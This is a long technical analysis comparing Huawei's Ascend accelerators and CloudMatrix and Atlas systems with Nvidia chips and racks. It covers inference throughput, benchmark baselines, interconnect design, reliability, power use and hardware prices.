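In the earlier tests, the 910C reached 2,360 tokens a second with 2,048-token prompts and 1,943 with 4,096-token prompts. Interpolating between these gives roughly 2,200 for a 3,000-token conversation. After adjustment, the newer system looks no faster than the old one, although interpolating between two points is only a rough check.

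The same team also ran R1 on all 384 chips, with attention on 480 dies and the experts on the other 288. Throughput was again 2,400 tokens a second per chip. That run left out prefill, which other servers handled.

Both tests used artificial workloads with fixed lengths, although the paper's conclusion describes 2,400 tokens a second as a production result. In the first test, the chips processed every prompt before starting to decode. The xDeepServe Team also describes a real production workload that used 64 chips for prefill and 64 for decode. Prompts averaged 13,000 tokens and answers 2,100. Users waited 0.9 seconds for the first token, and the average TPOT was 34.8 milliseconds. The team gives no throughput for this workload. Interpolating between the earlier results for 4,096-token prompts suggests about 1,400 tokens a second per decode chip at that TPOT, and the longer prompts would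 probably reduce it further.

Huawei's production system also uses the older 910B. It runs prefill on both the 910B and the 910C, but runs decode only on the 910C in CloudMatrix, whose faster network suits expert parallelism. The 910B can therefore contribute to large-model inference without that network, and estimates of China's inference capacity should account for it.

### Where the 60% figure comes from

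News articles often credit the 910C with 60% of an H100's inference performance. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100* attributes the figure to researchers at DeepSeek, but gives no model, number format, batch size or response time. It names only Yuchen Jin, in a discussion of training reliability rather than the test.

The Standard's *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia* traces the claim to an article by AGIHunt, an account on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. TrendForce, a market research firm, also cites AGIHunt. According to XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*, the DeepSeek reports behind the figure have since been deleted, so all that remains is a second-hand account of a test that nobody can now check. In 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips* still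 repeated the figure as the result of "earlier DeepSeek testing".

The Standard gives the figure as "up to 60 percent", which makes it a best case rather than an average. Readers can also confuse "the 910C is 60% as fast as the H100", which makes the H100 67% faster, with "the H100 is 60% faster", which puts the 910C at 62.5% of the H100's speed. That difference is small, but misstating the claim as "60% slower" would put the 910C at only 40% of the H100's speed.

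The 60% claim dates from early 2025, before Huawei published its CloudMatrix results. The 910C has 76% of the H100's arithmetic throughput and 96% of its memory bandwidth, so a 60% result would be consistent with untuned software. Tom's Hardware reported that hand-tuned kernels could improve the result. For DeepSeek-R1 on a CloudMatrix, the range of 84% to 90% is better documented, even though it comes from Huawei.

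### How baselines age

Zuo's team compared the 910C with Nvidia chips from 2022 and 2023, running software from the first half of 2025. By October 2025, SGLang running R1 on a GB200 NVL72 was processing 26,000 prompt tokens and generating 13,000 output tokens per second per chip, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* (2025). Those figures are 4.6 times the 910C's measured prefill speed and 6.7 times its decode speed. Part of the difference comes from the GB200 running R1's experts in FP4, a format the 910C lacks. The conversation lengths and response times may also have differed.

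Software can change results this much even when the chip stays the same. InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, repeats its tests as the software improves. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran at about 2,200 tokens a second per GB300 chip at its April 2026 release, according to PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang*. By June it ran at about 11,200, with each user still receiving roughly 50 tokens a second. The later test added multi-token prediction, so faster kernels and scheduling account for only part of the fivefold gain.

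The serving engine also affects measured throughput. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, the GB300 reached 6,182 tokens a second with vLLM on the same model, format and prompt lengths. This was little more than half of SGLang's June figure, even though each user received only 27 tokens a second and slower service normally allows higher throughput. Comparing an Ascend with the vLLM result instead of the SGLang one could therefore make the Ascend look almost twice as fast relative to the GB300.

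Even the gap between two Nvidia systems varies with the workload. In the vLLM test, the GB300 was 2.8 times as fast as the GB200, mainly because its larger memory allowed a better arrangement of the model. With DeepSeek-R1, the difference was only 9% at 93 tokens a second per user and 29% at 162, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 GB200 vs GB300*.

These InferenceX rates are not directly comparable with Huawei's 1,943. They appear to count prompt tokens as well as output, which is how Tech Buzz China and Cunningham treat them. In a test with 8,192 tokens in and 1,024 out, one token in nine is output, so at 11,200 total tokens a second, each GB300 would generate about 1,240 output tokens a second while also processing the prompts. Huawei's 1,943 covers only the decode chips, not the prefill chips that support them.

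Nvidia's *AI Inference* lists results for MLPerf, an industry benchmark that sets a minimum accuracy. A group of 288 GB300 chips reached 2.7 million tokens a second with R1, or 9,393 per chip. Nvidia's newer Rubin chip reached 16,435. A comparison with the H100 therefore shows how far Huawei has caught up with Nvidia's 2022 chip, not with the chips that leading US developers are now installing.

Huawei also compares its chip with a favourable baseline, the H20. *China’s Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* (Uko, 2026) reports the company's claim that the 950PR has about 2.87 times the H20's inference performance. This ratio, which the earlier estimate of the H20's peak also relies on, probably compares arithmetic speeds rather than serving speeds. Because the H20 has fast memory, the 950PR could be much faster in prefill and still be slower in decode.

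### Four Ascends to one Blackwell

The newest widely repeated ratio comes from a leaked transcript of a private Q&A with investors in July 2026. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series (Blackwell) chips. He did not present a benchmark, and the transcript is the only source for the remark.

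Tech Buzz China and Cunningham checked the ratio with a model of their own, based on specifications and published performance. Their answers depend on the work:

| Comparison | Ascends per Blackwell chip | Chips compared |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 | 950DT and GB300 |
| Peak arithmetic at 16 bits | 2.9–3.2 | 910C and Blackwell |
| Peak arithmetic in equivalent formats | 4.5–5.1 | 950 series and Blackwell |
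| Modelled inference throughput | 2.9–3.3 | 950DT and GB300 |
| Overall planning range for inference | 3–5 | Ascend and GB300 |
| Modelled training throughput | 8–10 | 910C or 950DT and GB300 |

Liang's ratio is reasonable for inference. One of their checks uses V4 Pro. They estimate that 16,000 Ascends could process 6.9 trillion tokens a day in theory, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion after allowing for downtime and uneven demand. A GB300 rack with 72 chips reached about 79 billion in an InferenceX test. In tokens per second per chip:

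- Ascend, in theory: 6.9 trillion ÷ 16,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds = 4,990
- Ascend, after allowances: 2,240 to 3,470
- GB300, measured: 79 billion ÷ 72 ÷ 86,400 seconds = 12,700

The GB300 is 2.5 times as fast as the theoretical Ascend and 3.7 to 5.7 times as fast as the adjusted one. The larger ratios account for downtime and uneven demand only for the Ascend, though GB300s in a real service would face them too. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham add that Nvidia's test used shorter prompts, faster settings and software tuned for its chips. Both points suggest that the true ratio is nearer the lower end, although software improvements for the GB300 since the test would raise it.

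The training ratio is less well supported. With the 950DT, the difference in peak arithmetic throughput accounts for a factor of about five. For the ratio to reach eight or ten, the Ascend's utilization (the share of peak throughput it achieves) must be only 50% to 63% of the GB300's. In He and colleagues' small tests, the Ascend 910's utilization was 91% of the H100's, so the rest of the utilization gap has to come from the losses that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume for communication, failures and recovery on large clusters.

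If three to five Ascends match one Blackwell chip for inference, DeepSeek's reported allocation of 16,000 Ascends can serve as many users as 3,200 to 5,300 Blackwells. If matching one Blackwell for training takes eight to ten Ascends, the same fleet can train a model only as fast as 1,600 to 2,000 Blackwells.

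## Judging whether many weak chips match fewer strong ones

If one Blackwell chip can do the work of several Ascends, Huawei can still compete by putting more Ascends into each system. Patel and colleagues make the best-known case that this works. The CloudMatrix 384 has so many more chips than an NVL72 that it leads not only in peak arithmetic but also in memory and bandwidth:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei's lead | 384 Blackwell chips |
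|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak, PFLOPS | 300 | 180 | 1.7 times | 960 |
| Memory, TB | 49 | 14 | 3.6 times | 74 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 times | 3,072 |
| Link bandwidth, one-way, TB/s | 151 | 65 | 2.3 times | 346 |

The last column compares equal numbers of chips, which reverses the result. With 384 chips each, Nvidia has 3.2 times Huawei's arithmetic throughput, 1.5 times its memory capacity and 2.5 times its memory bandwidth.

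Supporters of Huawei's approach can reply that 384 Blackwell chips fill more than five NVL72 racks, which don't work as one machine. According to Epoch AI, a Blackwell chip can send 900 GB/s to the other chips in its rack but only 100 GB/s to chips outside it. A 910C can send 392 GB/s to any of the other 383 chips in its system. Each Blackwell therefore has 2.3 times the link bandwidth of a 910C for jobs that fit on 72 chips. When a job needs 73 to 384 chips in constant contact, the 910C has almost four times the bandwidth for traffic that would leave Nvidia's rack.

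Memory is one reason to want the larger group. Huawei (2026) expects leading models to approach 10 trillion parameters, which would occupy 10 TB at one byte per parameter. An NVL72 could hold such a model with about 4 TB left for users' KV caches, while a CloudMatrix would have 39 TB left.

### How the CloudMatrix connects its chips

Zuo and colleagues describe a network with two tiers of switches, which Huawei calls the Unified Bus, or UB. Twelve of the 16 racks hold a total of 48 servers, each with eight 910C chips, four CPUs and seven switch chips. The other four racks hold 112 more switch chips, which connect the servers. A message to another server passes through a switch on the sender's board, one in a communication rack, and one on the receiver's board. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than inside a server, and the delay is less than a microsecond longer.

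Each switch chip in the communication racks has 48 ports, one for each server, so the design holds at most 48 servers, or 384 chips. Adding another server would require larger switches, a third tier of switches or less bandwidth per server. Zuo and colleagues calculate that switches cost the same per chip in systems of 192, 288 and 384 chips, because all three sizes use every port.

A larger system also leaves a smaller share of its chips idle. A job that needs ten chips in one system can't use five spare chips in each of two systems. In a simulation based on real job records, in which jobs needed groups of about ten chips on average, a 384-chip system kept over 94% of its chips allocated, compared with less than 91% for a 224-chip system.

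Sources disagree about whether the network uses copper. Patel and colleagues describe it as "100% Optics, 0% Copper". Epoch AI describes copper within each rack and optical links between racks, although its comparison table lists the network as optical. Huawei's paper doesn't name the material in its description of the switches, but the layout it gives resolves most of the disagreement. Every UB link either stays inside a server or runs to a switch in a communication rack, so no UB cable joins two servers in the same rack. Copper can carry the short connections inside a server, but the long links to the communication racks are almost certainly optical.

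The number of optical modules, which convert electrical signals to light and back, supports this reading. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 modules in total and 14 per chip, which gives 14 × 384 = 5,376 modules for the 384 chips. In Huawei's layout, each of the 48 servers has 7 switch chips with 16 links each to the communication racks, or 48 × 7 × 16 = 5,376 links. Each link carries a little over 200 gigabits a second, so a 400-gigabit module can serve about two of them. Two links therefore share a module at each end, and the 5,376 links need 5,376 modules, the same as the per-chip count gives. The remaining 1,536 modules probably serve the separate network that connects one CloudMatrix to another.

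### One decode step across 320 dies

Huawei's DeepSeek-R1 tests show what the fast network makes possible. The decode group had 320 dies with one expert on each, and 96 users per package. Because the model checks a drafted token for every user, each die handles 96 tokens per step. In each layer with experts, the step runs as follows:

1. Each die performs attention for its own users' tokens and picks eight experts for each token.
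2. The die compresses each token's data to 8 bits and writes a 7.5 KB message directly into the memory of each die that holds a chosen expert. The eight copies of 96 tokens come to about 5.9 MB.
3. Each die waits until all the others have signalled that their messages are complete, then runs its expert on the tokens it has received.
4. The dies return the results at 16 bits, in messages of 14 KB. This takes another 11 MB per die.
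5. Each die waits for the results for its own tokens, adds them up and starts the next layer.

These transfers would take 86 microseconds per layer at the full link speed of 196 GB/s per die, compared with about 340 microseconds over the 400-gigabit network that connected DeepSeek's H800 servers.

Connecting more chips adds this traffic, but up to a point it also makes each chip more productive, because the chip does more work with each weight it reads from memory. Zuo and colleagues split the tokens into two half-batches, so each expert receives about 430 tokens at a time. A die then performs about 850 operations per byte of weights it reads, well above the 910C's INT8 ridge point of 470. With the same number of users per die but only 32 dies, each expert would receive about 48 tokens, and a die would perform only 96 operations per byte and spend most of its time waiting for memory.

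Splitting each batch in half also hides some of the communication time. While one half goes through attention, the other goes through the experts, and each stage takes about 600 microseconds. This raised decode throughput by only 6% to 9%, compared with a reported 35% from a similar technique on H100s. The engineers attribute the small gain to the fast network, which leaves less waiting time to hide.

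### Why added chips bring smaller gains

A simple model shows where the gains run out:

time per step = W ÷ (N × s) + C

W is the amount of arithmetic, N is the number of chips, s is the speed of each, and C is the communication time that doesn't overlap with calculation. Adding chips shrinks the first term but not the second. Suppose a step needs 75 trillion operations, each 910C runs at its peak of 0.78 PFLOPS, and C stays at 100 microseconds:

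| 910C chips | Arithmetic, µs | Total, µs | Speed relative to 96 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1.0 |
| 192 | 500 | 600 | 1.8 |
| 384 | 250 | 350 | 3.1 |
| 768 | 125 | 225 | 4.9 |

Using eight times as many chips makes the step less than five times as fast. Real systems do somewhat worse, because C usually grows with the number of chips.

An NVL72 at its peak would need 417 microseconds for the arithmetic. If both systems lose 100 microseconds to communication, the NVL72's total is 517 microseconds, and the CloudMatrix is 1.5 times as fast instead of 1.7. The NVL72 is faster if the CloudMatrix's exposed communication time exceeds the NVL72's by more than 167 microseconds. That margin is specific to this step and would be half as large with half as much arithmetic.

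Adding users along with chips avoids most of this loss. In Huawei's communication tests, which kept the batch per die constant, the two exchanges took only 29% longer in total on 256 dies than on 8, while handling 32 times as many tokens. A large group of weak chips is therefore better at serving more people than at serving each person faster.

### Work that splits easily

The benefit of a large system depends on how often its chips have to wait for one another. If a model fits on one server, an operator can run a separate copy on every server and divide the users among them. The combined throughput of many weak chips is then almost the sum of their individual throughputs. The same would be true on an ordinary network, so CloudMatrix's expensive network adds little in this case.

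Training can divide the data among groups of chips, which combine their corrections once per step, or divide the layers among groups, which pass results along. Zuo and colleagues expect both kinds of traffic to need much less bandwidth than expert or tensor parallelism, so they can cross from one CloudMatrix to another. Expert parallelism exchanges data twice in every expert layer, and tensor parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication across several chips, so these two methods benefit most from a large scale-up domain.

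In a CloudMatrix, any chip can also load a stored KV cache from any server's memory over UB, so the operator doesn't have to send each request to the server that processed the earlier text. Using UB for these loads raised prefill throughput to as much as 1.52 times its level over the ordinary data centre network.

Huawei makes a much larger claim for training. *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出* ("The first Ascend 960 supernode with near-packaged optics is here"; 黄, 2026) reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, said communication takes over 40% of training time in conventional 100,000-chip clusters. He also cited a Huawei simulation in which clusters of roughly 4,000-chip supernodes had 2.75 times the MFU of clusters of eight-chip servers. If communication takes 40% of the time, removing all of it would multiply MFU by only 1.67 (1 ÷ 0.6). For MFU to rise 2.75 times, communication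 and other avoidable delays must take at least 64% of the time. The two figures are therefore compatible only if communication takes far more than 40% of the time or the supernodes also save time in some other way.

### Non-blocking networks and the Atlas 950

A network is non-blocking if all its chips can send at full speed at once, whichever chips they send to, as long as no receiver gets more than its link can carry. Engineers test this by measuring bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other. A non-blocking CloudMatrix should reach 192 × 0.392 = 75 TB/s in one direction, and an NVL72 36 × 0.9 = 32 TB/s.

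For both systems, the bandwidth per chip is therefore a good guide to the whole network. This isn't true of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei designed for up to 8,192 chips. Epoch AI explains that its network has three levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight of those groups in the full system. Huawei can't keep a network of this size non-blocking, so distant chips have to share links that may be congested.

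Huawei's figure of 1 TB/s per chip in each direction is injection bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. Xu got a total of 16 PB/s by adding up the two-way bandwidth of all 8,192 chips, so the total doesn't depend on how much data the links between groups of chips can carry. If those links could carry only a quarter of what the chips can inject, and every chip sent data to another group at once, each chip would get 0.25 TB/s, less than a 910C gets in a CloudMatrix.

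A careless layout could easily cause this. If a model's experts are spread evenly over all 8,192 chips and tokens are routed to them at random, 99% of the traffic leaves the rack and 87.5% leaves the group of 1,024. Software has to keep most exchanges local, for example by placing a full set of experts in each group. The chips then work as eight large systems that occasionally exchange data, which suits many jobs but is less capable than one computer with 8,192 chips.

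Epoch AI cites a Huawei figure that 96% of the messages in wide expert parallelism are two bytes, so the number of messages a chip can handle may matter more than its link bandwidth. But the messages that carry tokens in Huawei's R1 system are 7.5 to 14 KB. The two-byte messages are probably control signals, which could make up most of the messages but very little of the data.

According to Epoch AI, Huawei hasn't published the SuperPoD's bisection bandwidth or the bandwidth between pairs of chips at different distances. Huawei has published delays, including 2.1 microseconds between chips in different racks, but a delay measured on a quiet network doesn't show how the network performs under load.

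Huawei's performance forecast doesn't show whether utilization would rise or fall in the larger system, either. Xu predicted that the full SuperPoD would train 17 times as fast as the 384-chip system, with 21 times as many chips. If it trains in FP8, its peak throughput is 27 times as high, so the forecast implies that utilization falls by about a third. If it trains at 16 bits, its peak is only about 15 times as high, which implies a slight rise. Xu didn't specify a model or number format, so either is possible.

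### What Huawei has delivered

Xu scheduled the 8,192-chip system for the fourth quarter of 2026. The machines that Huawei has shown and put into service are one-eighth of that size:

- In July 2026, Huawei exhibited a working Atlas 950 for the first time, with 1,024 chips in 16 compute racks, according to 陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* ("Signals from the Atlas 950 SuperPoD's debut"). It used electrical links inside each rack and optical links between racks.
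- In September, 董 and 白 (2026), in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* ("Huawei releases new AI computing infrastructure"), reported that the Ascend 950 system was in commercial use, and gave its maximum size as 1,024 chips. Huawei's cloud service also uses 1,024-chip clusters, according to TechNode.
- In October, Huawei planned to show another 1,024-chip system at a conference in Jinan, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026), which describes 8,192 as what the architecture can support.

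None of these reports mentions a delivered 8,192-chip system. An analyst should therefore use 1,024 chips for current comparisons and treat 8,192 as a design limit. The next generation may follow the same pattern. In 2025, Xu announced an Atlas 960 with 15,488 chips, but the Atlas 960E that Huawei launched a year later holds up to 4,096.

Whether Huawei's Atlas 950 has more peak compute than Nvidia's newest system depends on how many chips the Atlas has. With 1,024 chips, it has a peak of 2,000 PFLOPS in FP4. An NVL72 with Rubin chips should reach about 2,500, using Epoch AI's estimate of 35 PFLOPS per chip, so Huawei would have less total compute with 14 times as many chips. With 8,192 chips, the Atlas would have more than six times as much compute as the Nvidia rack.

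### Failures and optical links

More chips also mean more failures. 陶 notes that Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 stopped 419 times in 54 days on about 16,000 Nvidia chips. That is one interruption for every 49,500 chip-hours. Matching the peak performance of a Blackwell cluster takes 3.2 times as many 910Cs, so if each chip failed at the same rate, the Ascend cluster would stop 3.2 times as often.

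The CloudMatrix's optical modules add more points of failure. An NVL72 connects its chips with copper and needs no optical modules for traffic within the rack. Suppose, for illustration, that each optical module fails once in a million hours on average. One of the CloudMatrix's 6,912 modules would then fail about every six days. In a cluster of 130 such systems, enough for 50,000 chips, one would fail about every hour.

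A failed module doesn't have to stop the work. Each server has 112 links to the communication racks, so losing a module that carries two of them reduces the server's bandwidth by less than 2% if the system can quickly route around the fault. Xu said that Huawei's newer systems detect optical faults and switch paths within about 100 nanoseconds, and that its optical links had become 100 times more reliable. The 100-fold figure can't be used to estimate availability without the original failure rate.

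Huawei says its latest design, the Atlas 960E, replaces 48,000 conventional optical modules (TechNode gives 40,000) with 5,500 optical engines placed close to the chips. It credits the change with doubling the time between faults, which means halving the fault rate. If the optics alone account for that improvement, they must have caused at least half of the faults in the conventional design.

In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar system, the DGX H100 NVL256, which would have linked 256 H100s through two tiers of switches and many optical modules. Nvidia never put it into production. Patel and colleagues, the only available source for the reasons, say it was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable.

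The NVL256 decision shows that Nvidia, which had a choice of chips, didn't consider a large optical domain worthwhile in 2022. It doesn't show that Huawei made a mistake, because Nvidia could get more performance by making each chip faster, while export controls leave Huawei few ways to do that. Nvidia is also returning to larger systems as the technology improves. Epoch AI lists a 576-chip Rubin Ultra system for 2028, with copper inside the racks and optical links between them.

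### Choosing the unit of comparison

The CloudMatrix can be 1.7 times as good as an NVL72 or less than a third as good, depending on which resource performance is divided by. That should be the resource the buyer, company or country would run out of first.

| What is limited | Unit | CloudMatrix's 16-bit peak relative to the NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| The number of chips that can work closely on one job | Per system | 1.67 |
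| The supply of finished chips | Per chip | 0.31 |
| Electricity | Per watt | About 0.4 |
| Money | Per dollar | Depends on the prices paid |
| Logic silicon | Per square millimetre of die | About 0.40 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Per terabyte | 0.47 |

The per-watt figure comes from Patel and colleagues. The silicon figure assumes two dies of 665 square millimetres in each 910C and two of about 850 in each Blackwell chip.

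The per-system figure shows only which machine can apply more arithmetic to a single, tightly connected job. It suits a laboratory that must serve a very large model and can buy either machine. Even then, the analyst should replace peak speeds with measured speeds on that job, and compare memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic if the job is mostly decode.

For a national total, the system is the wrong unit, because a better network can raise utilization but adds no chips.

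When manufacturing limits supply, systems should be compared by the performance they deliver from the same amount of the scarcest component. Ten CloudMatrix systems, for example, contain about 490 TB of high-bandwidth memory and have a combined peak of 3,000 PFLOPS. The same capacity of the faster memory used in Blackwell would equip 35 NVL72 racks, with a combined peak of 6,300 PFLOPS.

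## Adding power and price

According to Tom's Hardware, which took its figures from SemiAnalysis, a CloudMatrix 384 uses about 559 kW and a GB200 NVL72 about 145 kW. Dividing each figure by the system's 16-bit peak gives the power behind each unit of performance:

- CloudMatrix 384: 559 kW ÷ 300 PFLOPS = 1.86 W per TFLOPS
- GB200 NVL72: 145 kW ÷ 180 PFLOPS = 0.81 W per TFLOPS

Huawei's system therefore needs 2.3 times as much power for the same peak performance.

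### Why published ratios run from 2.3 to 2.6

Patel and colleagues say that the CloudMatrix takes 4.1 times the power of an NVL72 and 2.5 times as much per operation, but their subtitle gives 2.6. Small changes in the inputs produce all of these ratios:

| NVL72 power | CloudMatrix peak | Power per operation, relative to the NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| 145 kW | 300 PFLOPS | 2.3 |
| 136 kW (559 ÷ 4.1) | 300 PFLOPS | 2.5 |
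| 136 kW | 289 PFLOPS (752 TFLOPS per chip) | 2.6 |
| 129 kW | 300 PFLOPS | 2.6 |

The second row assumes that the CloudMatrix figure stayed at 559 kW and the Nvidia figure changed. The last two rows could explain the 2.6, but it could also be left over from an earlier draft. The ratio falls to 2.1 with the lower published peak for a Blackwell chip, 2,250 TFLOPS.

The calculations below use 2.3, because both of its power figures are available. The choice matters less than utilization, which can double the gap.

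### Rated power, measured draw and overhead

Epoch AI sorts power figures into four nested categories: the chips, the servers, all IT equipment (which adds the switches between servers) and the whole facility, including cooling. The 559 kW for a CloudMatrix includes networking and storage, so it is an IT equipment figure. To estimate facility power, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others. With those multipliers, a CloudMatrix needs 671 to 783 kW of facility power.

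These figures describe a system at full load. Measurements of Ascend power are scarce, but Shan and Patel recorded a 950PR drawing 203 W with no program running. Huawei rates its Atlas 350 card, which has a 950PR with the same number of cores, at under 600 W, so an idle chip may use at least a third of its full power. Electricity costs therefore continue while a cluster waits for a failed server to restart.

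Estimates for whole sites don't independently confirm the CloudMatrix power figure of 1.84 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 221 MW of IT power and 910C chips equal to 123,000 H100s, which gives almost the same figure, 1.80 kW. But Epoch estimated the site's power from its cooling equipment, then calculated its compute from that power using an assumed chip efficiency. The two figures are close because Epoch's assumed efficiency is close to SemiAnalysis's.

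### Where the CloudMatrix's power goes

We know the number of each component, but not how much power most of them use. In this rough budget, the chip figure is twice the estimated 400 W of a 910B, because a 910C has twice the logic and memory. The other per-component values are illustrative and have no source.

| Component | Number | Assumed power each | Total, kW | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C chips | 384 | 800 W | 307 | 55% |
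| Ordinary processors | 192 | 300 W | 58 | 10% |
| Switch chips | 448 | 150 W | 67 | 12% |
| Optical modules | 6,912 | 6 W | 41 | 7% |
| Fans, storage, conversion losses and the rest | – | Remainder | 86 | 15% |

Epoch AI estimates the power of a whole data centre by multiplying the rated power of its chips by 2.5. For 307 kW of chips, this rule of thumb gives 768 kW, which is within the range of 671 to 783 kW calculated above.

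The chips contribute more to the CloudMatrix's efficiency gap than the optics, which are often blamed for its power use. Removing all the optical modules in this budget would only reduce the gap from a factor of 2.3 to 2.1. At 800 W for 781 TFLOPS, a 910C alone uses 1.02 W per TFLOPS. The entire NVL72 uses less than that per TFLOPS, even with its processors and switches included, so no improvement to the network could close the gap.

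### One training run on each system

Peak efficiency becomes energy per useful operation when divided by utilization:

energy = operations × system power ÷ (peak throughput × MFU)

A run of 10^25 operations, about the size of LongCat-2.0's, would need 5,180 MWh on CloudMatrix systems at 100% MFU and 2,240 MWh on NVL72s. Realistic values raise both figures:

| Case | CloudMatrix MFU | NVL72 MFU | CloudMatrix, MWh | NVL72, MWh | Ratio |
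|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal utilization | 30% | 30% | 17,300 | 7,500 | 2.3 |
| Close to earlier results | 20% | 25% | 25,900 | 9,000 | 2.9 |
| Poorly tuned Ascend software | 15% | 35% | 34,500 | 6,400 | 5.4 |

The middle case uses the recalculated MFU of Pangu Ultra MoE for Ascend and the MFU from small tests of a mixture-of-experts model on H100s for Nvidia. All three cases assume 16-bit training and full power throughout. If the NVL72s trained in FP8 at the same MFU, they would need half as much energy, and the ratio in the middle case would rise to 5.8.

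To estimate electricity costs, the next table adds 30% to the middle case's energy use for cooling and other overhead. The Chinese price is $56 per MWh, which Tom's Hardware reports for some regions in 2025, down from a national average of $90.70 in 2022. The US price of $85 per MWh is an assumption.

| System | Energy with overhead | Cost at $56 per MWh | Cost at $85 per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 33,600 MWh | $1.9 million | $2.9 million |
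| GB200 NVL72 | 11,600 MWh | $0.7 million | $1.0 million |

At these prices, a Chinese developer with CloudMatrix systems pays 1.9 times as much for electricity as an American one with NVL72s. China's cheaper power offsets about a third of the difference in energy use, but the two electricity bills differ by less than a million dollars.

### Energy per generated token

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300, and that a 910C uses about three times as much as a 950DT. Both estimates come from the same model as their throughput ratios, not from power measurements.

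The 910C estimate is plausible. Each 910C's share of a CloudMatrix's power is 1.46 kW, and Huawei measured 1,943 tokens a second per chip with DeepSeek-R1, so decode takes 0.75 joules per token. Each Blackwell chip's share of an NVL72's power is 2.0 kW, and SGLang reached 13,000 tokens a second per chip with the same model, or 0.15 joules per token. The 910C used about 4.8 times as much energy per token, though Nvidia's use of FP4 accounts for part of that gap.

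The parity in throughput per watt between the 950DT and the GB300 is harder to accept. The same model gives a GB300 2.9 to 3.3 times the throughput of a 950DT, so parity requires the 950DT to use about a third as much power. Figures for Meta's Aiken data centre in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) work out to 2.2 kW of IT power per B300 chip, so a 950DT would have to use only about 0.7 kW, including its share of the server and network.

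Other power figures are much higher. Huawei's Atlas 650E server draws up to 1.8 kW for each of its eight chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that a new building at Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia will add 135 MW for about 76,000 950DTs. That is also 1.8 kW each, though Epoch may have started from the same server rating. At 1.8 kW, a 950DT would use 2.4 to 2.7 times as much energy per token as a GB300.

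The comparison with the 910C supports the same conclusion. If a 950DT used 1.8 kW, it would have to generate 3.7 times as many tokens as a 910C to be three times as efficient, even though it has only 1.25 times the memory bandwidth. At 0.7 kW, it would need to generate only 1.4 times as many. The power figure used in the model therefore seems to be close to that of the bare chip or card. An analyst should treat parity as the best case for the 950DT until someone measures a full system under load.

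Nvidia's own efficiency claims need similar care. In *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*, Nvidia claims the GB300 system delivers up to 25 times the performance per watt of the H100's generation.

### What the hardware costs

Huawei doesn't publish a price list for these chips, so estimates rely on press reports. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported in March that the 950PR would cost about 50,000 yuan ($6,900) per card, and a premium version with faster HBM about 70,000 yuan ($9,700). The Information reported that prices rose 20% within weeks, as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent placed bulk orders ahead of DeepSeek V4's release.

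ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts a whole CloudMatrix 384 system at about $8 million. That is $20,800 per chip, with its share of the processors, switches and optics, and $26,700 per PFLOPS of 16-bit peak. An NVL72 would be cheaper per PFLOPS at any price below $4.8 million.

Epoch AI compares the 950DT with Nvidia's B300, using an assumed price of $20,000 for Huawei's chip and roughly $40,000 for Nvidia's. The 950DT then offers 3.4 times less FP4 performance per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Epoch notes that no authoritative price for the 950DT exists. If it is the premium version in the March report, it costs half as much as Epoch assumed:

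| Chip and price | FP4 TFLOPS per dollar | Memory bandwidth, GB/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| B300 at $40,000 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 950DT at $20,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 950DT at $9,700 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 950PR at $6,900 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

At the lower price, the 950DT is only 1.6 times worse than the B300 on arithmetic and twice as good on bandwidth.

Huawei's revenue supports the lower price. In *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*, Wu reported for the Financial Times that the company's AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025 and was expected to reach about $12 billion in 2026. Dividing these figures by Epoch's estimates of 800,000 chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026 gives an average of about $9,400 per chip in 2025 and $8,000 in 2026.

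Epoch's estimated product mix for 2026 allows a closer check. It includes 750,000 950PRs, which would bring in $5.2 billion at $6,900 each, and 320,000 950DTs, which would bring in $6.4 billion at $20,000 each. That leaves only $0.4 billion for 430,000 910Cs, or less than $1,000 each. If the 950DT price is $9,700 instead, the 910C price comes out at a more believable $8,700. The check isn't conclusive, because Huawei keeps some chips for its own cloud and may not record all of the late-2026 chips as sales until 2027.

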